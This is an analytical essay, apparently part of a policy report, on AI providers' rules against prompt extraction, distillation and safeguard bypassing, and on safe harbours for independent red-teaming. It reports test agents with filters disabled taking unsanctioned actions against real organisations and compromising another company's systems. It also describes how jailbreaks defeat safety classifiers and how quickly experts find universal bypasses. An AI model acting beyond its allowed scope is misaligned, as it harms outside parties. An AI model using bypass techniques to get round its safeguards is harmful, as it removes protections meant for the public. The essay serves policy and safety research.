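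Rights holders' grievance starts earlier, when a developer trains a model on their work. Copyright lets an author decide who may copy a book and on what terms, and many authors never agreed to any copying by AI developers. When a model reproduces a chapter on request, it makes a copy that the author didn't sell. The author's right to refuse applies even if most users want something else from the model.

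However, a rule against users is an odd remedy for that grievance, since it makes users responsible for requesting text that is in the model because of how the provider trained it. Many authors would presumably rather the provider prevented the recitation or paid for a licence, but the provider's contract with its users gives authors neither. Authors aren't parties to that contract and generally can't enforce it. OpenAI does accept infringement notices from copyright owners, and its terms provide for closing repeat infringers' accounts "where appropriate".

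A clause in Mistral AI's consumer terms serves rights holders much more directly. When a web search returns images or snippets from other people's sites, the user may only view them, and may not redistribute them, use them in machine learning or build a commercial product with them. The clause covers material the model finds through web search, but doesn't protect authors whose books the model memorised in training.

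### Liability and business customers' trust

Providers have their own reasons to care about other people's copyrights, because they have promised to cover some of the cost of infringement claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company indemnifies API customers against claims that their output infringes somebody's intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if the customer or its users knew or should have known about the infringement. Someone who extracts a novel chapter by chapter knows whose work it is, so the exception spares OpenAI the cost of deliberate extraction. A written ban makes it harder for the user to claim ignorance.

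Mistral AI's partner terms put still more of the risk on the customer. A business that deliberately uses a Mistral model to reproduce a copyrighted manual breaks the contract, so it loses Mistral's indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from the breach. It must also indemnify Mistral against a suit by the manual's owner. The contract normally caps damages at the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to breaches of the restrictions on use. A clause that appears to protect the manual's owner therefore also protects Mistral, perhaps more reliably than it protects the owner, because Mistral can enforce it.

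Providers also want extraction forbidden because they need their customers' trust, although their policies don't give this as a reason. They want hospitals, banks and law firms to connect confidential files to their models. A bank that expects strangers to extract those files through prompts won't connect them, and will have less reason to pay for the model. The provider and its customers therefore both have an interest in keeping the files confidential. But a rule in a policy can reassure a bank only so far, because people intent on taking its files are unlikely to obey it.

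### How a clause helps to keep a secret

A contract clause against extraction can also help an operator in court, even if it never deters anybody. American and European law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. An operator that wants its instructions treated as a trade secret must therefore show that it tried to guard them, and adding terms that forbid extraction is one of the cheapest steps it can take. Such terms also make it harder for a competitor to claim that it obtained the instructions honestly.

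In Mistral's partner terms, each side acknowledges that the other's confidential information may include trade secrets "having significant commercial value". Each agrees to take reasonable steps against disclosure and to bind its own staff and consultants in writing. These duties don't cover information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. When customers receive a model's weights, Mistral watermarks each copy so that it can trace a leak, and the customer must report any leak immediately.

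That confidentiality clause covers only what the two companies give each other. It doesn't bind a stranger who types into the customer's app, so an operator needs its own terms with its users. Even those may not be enough if the bot recites its instructions to anyone who asks. OWASP's advice not to consider a system prompt a secret is sensible engineering, but it is awkward for an operator that has to convince a court it was guarding one. Technical barriers also help. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes two that OpenAI uses to protect hidden reasoning. Classifiers check for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools, and the API discards earlier reasoning if someone edits the messages that came before it. OpenAI built these to stop copying, but they would also be evidence that it took reasonable steps to protect a secret.

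OpenAI's terms ban reverse engineering, which American trade secret law doesn't treat as improper in itself. Anyone who buys a product may normally take it apart to see how it works. A user who accepts the terms gives up some of that freedom, except where the law doesn't let OpenAI restrict it.

OpenAI relies on its contract most of all to protect the model's abilities. Its consumer terms give users ownership of the output and transfer to them whatever rights OpenAI has in it, "if any". So a user who trains a competing model on ChatGPT's answers is, as far as OpenAI is concerned, using their own text but breaking a promise about how to use it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, would attach more weight to such promises when the resulting model is for a foreign adversary. Its definition of unauthorised access includes getting around a provider's contractual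 controls as well as its technical ones.

### Safety or competition

OpenAI justifies its policy's section on training other models entirely by safety, warning that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". A developer who wants to copy a model's programming skill will collect its answers to programming questions but has no need to collect its refusals, so the copy may learn to write an attack program without learning when to decline. On the day the policy took effect, OpenAI also published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, whose first heading is "Why distillation is a safety issue".

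Anthropic makes the same argument, citing bioweapons and cyberattacks, and adds two political arguments. It says foreign developers could pass the copied abilities to their governments for surveillance and military use. It also says distillation lets Chinese companies close a lead that American limits on chip exports are meant to preserve, and makes those limits look ineffective.

The wording of OpenAI's ban nevertheless fits competition better than safety. It depends on whether the new model is intended as a substitute for one of OpenAI's, regardless of the new model's safeguards. A competitor would break the rule even if its copy had stricter safeguards than OpenAI's, while a customer that trained a model with careless safeguards for a niche OpenAI doesn't serve might not. Older contracts also contain much the same prohibition without the safety reason. The consumer terms of January 2026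 forbid using output to develop models that "compete with OpenAI", and a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses does the same, with an exception for permitted uses.

Anthropic's clause doesn't depend on danger either. A researcher who trains a spam filter on ten thousand emails labelled by Claude needs authorisation, although a spam filter without safeguards poses little danger. The Frontier Model Forum similarly relies on permission. It calls distillation authorised when a company distils its own models or uses an open model whose licence allows it, and says adversarial distillation often involves breaking a developer's terms. Permission is a workable test for a contract, but it doesn't measure risk. Mistral AI is more candid. Its consumer terms forbid using image outputs to train a competing image generator, but they don't give safety as the reason and have no similar clause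 for text.

Providers concede that distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic calls it a widely used training method, and OpenAI's business terms let customers train classifiers on output if they don't distribute them. OpenAI objects to "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", according to a memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. On this view, safety and competition mostly coincide, because a model good enough to replace the best ones is also good enough to need safeguards. A rule against substitutes therefore covers the dangerous copies and leaves out the harmless classifiers. A provider could add that it cannot inspect a rival's safeguards, and that requiring the rival to ask permission first at least gives it the chance to do so.

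OpenAI has some evidence for part of this. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) describes an internal study in which models trained on another model's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it. The advantage persisted after further training by reward, at least when the models had more computing power to spend on each answer. That is a good reason to withhold the exact reasoning of a model with dangerous skills. But the study compared skill, so it doesn't show that distilled models end up less safe. Providers are right that copies don't reliably inherit safeguards, but a developer who has copied a model's abilities can still add safeguards, as it would have to for a model it trained from scratch. Some developers will do this well, and others won't do it at all.

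The safety reason therefore justifies only a ban on copying the most dangerous abilities into models without adequate safeguards, which is narrower than the rules OpenAI and Anthropic have written. The rest of what they forbid protects their investment. Anthropic complains that competitors can acquire its abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them, and CNAS points out that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft and that distillation gets around this protection. A company can legitimately ask its customers not to use its product to replace it. The safety and commercial claims would be easier to judge if the providers made them separately.

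Operators and authors have no stake in the text of hidden reasoning, and the provider's interest in hiding it conflicts with the interests of its paying customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an agent is doing. He concedes that it isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a user who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something. OpenAI also has a safety reason for hiding the reasoning, which is to keep dangerous skills from spreading to other models.

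## The opposing views: independent testers and critics of the extraction ban

Users who can't read a model's reasoning have to take the provider's word for what the model is doing, and independent testers complain that the same is true of safeguards. If a provider announces that its filters stop requests for weapons, outsiders can check this only by making such requests and trying to get them past the filters, which the rules forbid. Some critics of the extraction ban think operators shouldn't keep secrets in a system prompt at all, some want to read the instructions that shape the answers they get, and some say that AI developers routinely learn from each other's models.

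### The case for testing without an invitation

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) sets out the testers' case at length. Its 23 authors came from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. Their main worry was that companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforced them, deterred honest research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. They also saw a conflict of interest in the alternative, testing by invitation. A company that picks its own examiners can pick friendly ones and limit what they look at, and examiners who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. The paper quotes a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

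The paper also points to flaws that outsiders found in models after their release. Researchers showed, for example, that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could use a provider's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without the provider noticing. A company's own team may miss such flaws because it is small and doesn't speak every language the company's users do. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported the bypass that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

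*Security practices in AI development* (2025) suggests that companies' own red teaming can work as security theatre, in which a company acknowledges a danger and then demonstrates that it is already responding. This can reassure governments and customers whether or not the tests find much.

These are good reasons to have someone other than the provider decide who may test, but weaker reasons to let anyone test, and Longpre and colleagues don't ask for that.

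### How much research the rules have stopped

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether each suspension was unfair. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult when the company also blocks the old credit card and email address. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

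Researchers also had reason to fear lawsuits. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

The amount of research that never happened is much harder to estimate. For this, the paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who described several ways of avoiding risk. Some waited for others to go first. Some chose milder subjects, such as harmless text prompts instead of offensive images or a model's use of tools. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said researchers may also fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

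This wasn't a survey, and it produced no numbers. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the people they asked also stood to gain from the proposed protections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter that the authors published alongside the paper. The letter shows that experienced researchers wanted protection, but not how many had dropped a project for lack of it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, went further, accusing companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

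The models that researchers choose to test give some indirect evidence of whether rules against extraction deter them. In 2024 much of the work was on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and attack without risking an account. But much of it was also on OpenAI's models, because enforcement there was often lax, so the rules clearly didn't deter everyone. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects people who test models, attacked five open-weight models. In its ethics statement, the researchers say they used only models for which they had "license permission or institutional authorization". They may have preferred open models for other reasons, such as cost. Still, if careful researchers attack only models they have permission to attack, they will scrutinize the most popular closed models less.

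In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined. Anthropic and Google were not among the three, but both now offer one. However, OpenAI's policies now explicitly forbid unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher who appeals a ban for it has to argue for an exception.

### What a safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily adopt two kinds of safe harbour for good-faith research. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue, treats the research as authorised under the main American anti-hacking law, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

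The second is technical and protects the researcher's account. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith research, and not to limit research because the results might embarrass it. It also promises a timely and independent review of research proposals, an appeals process, and the return of any account it suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has opened to testing, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call this the most important condition of the legal safe harbour, because Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgement in their security programmes at the time. The safe harbour covers only civil claims by the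 company, so a researcher who generates illegal images could still face prosecution.

The proposal judges people by their conduct afterwards. A criminal who claims to be a researcher gains little, because he would have to show that he had reported what he found and followed the other rules. This works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for accounts, where a provider has to decide whether to allow further attempts while they are still coming in. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty. They suggest that universities and non-profit organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan manages academic access to Meta's social media data. If a company won't share the power to approve researchers, they would settle for a transparent appeals process.

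Even honest research can produce dangerous text. The simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* yielded usable technical detail about making the poison ricin, and the researchers removed that detail before publishing their examples. A safe harbour can require such precautions, but the provider has to trust every researcher to follow them and to store the full text securely.

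In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that invite outsiders to find flaws in companies' systems, offered its customers a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Customers who adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. According to HackerOne's guide, the safe harbour covers "safety bypasses" as well as unintended output. Like Longpre and colleagues, HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and it adds that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne says the text is in line with several recommendations to extend safe harbours to AI research, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that argues for a robust way for outsiders to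 disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

But customers have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes. HackerOne names Anthropic as a user of its platform, which doesn't mean that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour.

The safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. For example, a shop might adopt it for a returns bot that runs on OpenAI's model. The shop can promise not to sue a tester who gets past the bot's restrictions, but OpenAI could still close the tester's own OpenAI account or object to the shop about the traffic.

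### The authorised routes

Providers can reply that serious testers should ask first, since providers have reason to vet people who want dangerous abilities. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, the researchers found many previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. This is evidence that invited testers can be rigorous too, although a doctoral student can't insist on proper access the way a government can.

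Anthropic has the most detailed scheme. Since October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to security professionals whose work Anthropic's filters would otherwise block. The table compares these levels with the other main routes.

| Route | Who qualifies | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and verified individuals on paid plans | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware | Penetration testing and developing attack tools |
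| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Fewer blocks on authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Individuals, and tests of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Fewer blocks on high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Individuals, and most infrastructure operators |
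| Anthropic: vulnerability disclosure policy | Good-faith researchers looking for a reportable flaw | Support for publication at an agreed time | Anything beyond the minimum needed to prove the flaw |
| OpenAI: red-team network | Applicants whom OpenAI vets and selects | Testing that OpenAI commissions | Testing that OpenAI doesn't commission |
| OpenAI: case-by-case exceptions | Particular partners | The uses that OpenAI approves | Everything else |
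| HackerOne: AI safe harbour | Good-faith researchers testing an adopter's systems | No legal action and limited exemptions from terms | Systems the adopter doesn't own or control |

An independent researcher or open-source maintainer can get Defense Access fairly easily. They need a paid account, a government-issued photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is much harder to get. A small testing firm without an official listing or accreditation must show, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and has two testers with recognised certificates. Anthropic also requires background checks and aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays. A university can apply as an organisation, but a research group that studies how models fail may struggle because Anthropic's list of suitable evidence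 is written for professional red teams.

A bigger problem for independent testers is that the programme relaxes some of Claude's safeguards so that approved users can test other software, but doesn't authorise attacks on the safeguards themselves. The usage policy still applies in full, including its ban on unauthorised bypassing, and the biology safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic relaxes a filter for a researcher's account, the researcher can no longer use that account to measure how well the filter holds for everyone else.

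The programme also repeats the term that testers most dislike, which lets Anthropic "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is reasonable for a tool that can help people attack power grids, but it is a poor basis for independent research because Anthropic can stop research into its own systems.

Anthropic's disclosure policy is closer to what testers want. According to CyberScoop, the company expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists, and not to publish details without notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. The limit on testing suits conventional software flaws, which one demonstration can prove. But a model's safeguard may stop an attack 99 times and fail on the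 hundredth. Measuring how often it fails takes many attempts, and a researcher who makes them has arguably gone beyond the minimum.

OpenAI runs a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, and says it values hackers acting in good faith. In 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it broadened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found the scope ambiguous. OpenAI's current ban on unsolicited safety testing makes the safe harbour harder to rely on. Its red-team network avoids this problem because OpenAI commissions the work, but OpenAI also chooses who does it. CyberScoop reports that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme accepts applications for research on safety and misuse.

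These routes are therefore much more useful to a penetration tester whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked by a filter than to a researcher who wants to publish an unflattering measurement of the filter itself. Providers could meet much of the researcher's need without opening their models to everyone by letting an outside body approve the tests. None of the routes in the table works that way, although the US government takes part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access.

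### Secrets in system prompts

Security engineers argue that when a user extracts a system prompt, operators either exaggerate the harm or have only themselves to blame for it. In its 2025 guidance, OWASP says operators shouldn't use a system prompt as a security control or put passwords or database details in it.

The guidance gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's ordinary software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns the limit but still can't exceed it. If only the model enforces it, a persuasive customer may get past it without seeing the prompt. Keeping the prompt secret adds little protection in either case. The guidance also links to public collections of leaked prompts, including the one for OpenAI's voice mode, so operators have been warned that prompts leak.

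Operators answer that secrecy has some defensive value, because an attacker who knows a prompt's rules can plan around them. They add that OWASP is concerned with security, while many operators worry more about competitors.

Advice about what an operator should do also doesn't settle what a user may do. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked has been careless but still owns it. OWASP's argument weakens the operator's claim of harm much more than it supports a user's right to the text.

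### Reading the instructions behind an answer

Advocates of openness claim that users have something like a right to know what a model was told to do. They argue that users can't judge an answer properly without knowing this. Someone who asks a shop's bot for the best phone, for example, can't tell whether its hidden instructions favour the shop's own brand. The same problem arises when people ask a general chatbot about politics, but there one company's instructions may affect millions of conversations.

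In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published Grok's prompts. Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. These decisions show that a provider can publish its prompts and stay in business. They also weaken the case for treating every system prompt as a secret, since extracting a published prompt harms nobody.

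Providers and operators can answer that this argument covers only some prompts. The public has an interest in a general chatbot's instructions on politics, but much less in how a telephone company's bot phrases an apology. An operator could also disclose that its bot favours its own products without publishing the whole prompt. A user who suspects a hidden bias may also be wrong, and extraction would then expose the operator's work with no benefit to the public.

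A company that voluntarily publishes a prompt may use a different one, or may leave out instructions that it adds only in certain conversations. Outsiders can check by extracting the prompt in use and comparing it with the published one. Advocates of openness therefore need permission to check a company's account of its own product, just as independent testers do.

### Learning from rivals' models

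On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI, Musk's own AI company, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," Musk replied, according to the *New York Times*, as quoted by TechRound. He also said xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Reuters reported that he later said it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

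Musk's testimony is good evidence about xAI, because he admitted under oath to something that could embarrass his company. It is weaker evidence about other companies, because he had an obvious reason to say that the whole industry does it, and the reports don't mention any examples he gave. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also says that distillation is common in AI, but adds that it is "becoming less and less accepted".

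His remark about validation also describes something different from training on a rival's answers. "Validate" could mean asking ChatGPT and the developer's own model the same questions to see which does better, which OpenAI still allows, or training the model on the attempts that ChatGPT graded best, which OpenAI forbids.

The practice seems to have continued after the trial. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that two Chinese developers had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the same month, Downing's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* (2026) covered a much smaller developer, the YouTuber PewDiePie, who said OpenAI had banned him twice over distillation while he was building a model for people to run at home.

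The critics' best argument is that engineers in most industries study competing products, and customers benefit when they do. A small developer can't afford to generate all its training material from scratch, so a strict ban favours companies that are already large. Providers answer that copying a model goes further than studying it, because the copy acquires abilities that somebody else paid to develop. Both points are fair. Many companies distil, but that doesn't show that they had permission. Enforcement may just be weak, and each company may expect its rivals to do the same.

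### The charge of double standards

The sharpest criticism is that the providers built their models from enormous amounts of text and images, much of it used without asking the people who made it, and now object when others train on what the models produce. Koebler (2026), in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, accuses the providers of accepting copyright circumvention when a massive company is "scraping the entire internet" but not when ordinary people use the resulting tools on their own devices.

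Koebler wrote about people who used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to replace the software on gadgets they owned, for instance to remove surveillance advertising from a smart television. Several said the AI companies had blocked their requests or restricted their accounts. Koebler concluded that large AI companies were protecting other large companies.

One of the cases he mentions fits that conclusion badly. OpenAI banned a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse" on 23 October 2026, after he used its tools to analyse his own Samsung television. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！* (2026), he lost access to about $500 of credit. OpenAI restored the account eleven days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. An OpenAI engineer had already said that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that nothing forbade reverse engineering with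 Codex. The ban looks like a filtering error rather than a policy of protecting Samsung.

The wider charge doesn't depend on that case. A provider can answer that anyone who trains on its outputs first agreed not to, while it had no such agreement with most of the people whose pages it collected. That difference matters in contract law, but it is little comfort to authors, who had no agreement because the provider didn't ask them for one. If developers should get permission before training on other people's work, the rule has to cover both kinds of training. Those who think anything published is fair material will find it hard to explain why a model's answers are different.

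The charge damages the providers' moral position more than their rules. If training on books without permission was wrong, training on ChatGPT's answers doesn't compensate the authors, and it may let one more company benefit from their work without paying. The authors' grievance supports requiring permission and payment, and few of them would gain from a general freedom to copy.

### Other people's private data

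Testers and providers agree that researchers should not deliberately access the other customer's file in the telephone company example. Longpre and colleagues propose rules that forbid researchers to deliberately access, change or use data belonging to others, including confidential data. A researcher who comes across such data by accident must stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy. HackerOne protects only research designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and gives extortion as an example of bad faith.

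Critics of the extraction ban don't need customers' files either. OWASP objects to keeping secrets in prompts, but it wants operators to guard records more strictly. An operator can disclose a bot's instructions without disclosing customer records, and a competitor can copy a model's programming skill without seeing those records. A tester can usually prove that a bot leaks files by using one of her own accounts to request the records of another.

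## How much harm bypassing does and how well filters hold

Someone who gets past a model's safety filter may put other people at risk, depending on what the model can do without the filter, whereas a tester who asks a bot for the records of her own second account puts nobody at risk. A rule against trying to bypass filters mostly punishes curious people if people rarely do harm with a bypassed model, or if anyone can defeat any filter in ten minutes. The rule is much easier to defend if filters usually work and what they block is dangerous.

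### What current models can do with their safeguards off

The clearest evidence of the danger comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The institute had not seen any model get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

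Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a simulated network. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

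The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore shows what the models can do without them, but not how many people try to get at those capabilities or how many succeed. It also doesn't show that a jailbroken copy of the public version would do as well, because a criminal would have to keep bypassing the safeguards for hours of work, not just for a single answer.

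The evidence in biology is older and less dramatic. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared non-experts who used leading models with non-experts who had only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Such a plan is still far from a weapon, but the institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

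Two accidents in 2026 show that models with weakened safeguards can harm outsiders even when nobody is trying to misuse them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a similar accident at OpenAI, agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says later testing suggests that the company's production safeguards would have prevented this. That conclusion is plausible, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. No user bypassed safeguards in either case, so neither accident is evidence of how much harm jailbreakers do.

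### How a classifier learns written rules

For years, trained refusal was the main barrier between users and abilities like these. Providers now add classifiers, and Anthropic has published the most about how it builds them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A constitution for chemistry might allow questions about how soap works and forbid questions about producing nerve agents.

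A language model then writes many example requests and answers of each kind. The developers vary these examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise different ways of asking, and add a lot of harmless text to reduce false positives. They train the classifiers on this collection to score new text, and choose the score above which the system blocks it. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to provide them.

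The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But they added about 23% to the computing needed and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many forbidden requests, but the prototype refused far too many harmless questions to be usable. When Anthropic let the public try a version in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within days.

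### The 2026 successor

The input and output classifiers could both miss a harmful exchange if the question and the answer each looked harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the Anthropic team added a first check that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

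In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe, which uses the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. As the model produces each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results. In its simplest form, the calculation is p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns the total into the probability p that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

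A probe that checks every token can raise a false alarm over one odd word, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. They also gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it wouldn't learn to flag a harmless opening because some conversations that began that way later turned harmful. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

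Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table shows the results.

| System | Cost relative to the older classifiers | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused |
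|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is the drop in computing cost. The older classifiers added about 23% to the computing bill, while the new system adds roughly 1%, so providers no longer have much financial reason to go without one. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so this figure isn't the false positive rate.

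The final system is probably more robust than the older classifiers, but this is less certain than it looks in the table because testers found so few flaws. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours. If it had been as vulnerable as the older classifiers, they would have found three or four on average in the same number of attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

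According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although it took substantial effort and automated tools. A record of no universal jailbreaks may therefore partly reflect who was looking for them. The tests also cover only one group of weapons, for which Anthropic wrote the rules and chose the questions.

Getting past a filter also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two bypasses on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. For somebody handling dangerous chemicals, a model that is wrong half the time may be worse than no model. But the two bypasses differed enough that a determined attacker could probably find one that reduces accuracy less.

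### How long skilled attackers need

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested up to the end of 2025. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so they largely avoided the loss of accuracy that Anthropic measured. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse, but for another released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method.

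Seven hours is one day's work for a professional, though a long time for a hobbyist. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, which is the main reason to think filters are useful even though experts can defeat them. But if an expert publishes the method, novices no longer need that extra time, at least until the provider fixes the weakness.

Protection is also uneven. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to bypass. Some malicious requests worked without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In one public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. The institute concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

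In 2026, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI's next generation did much better in the company's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, without classifiers, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. These comparisons favor the new model because OpenAI had the prompts written to defeat earlier models. To test whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker whose output it hadn't used in training.

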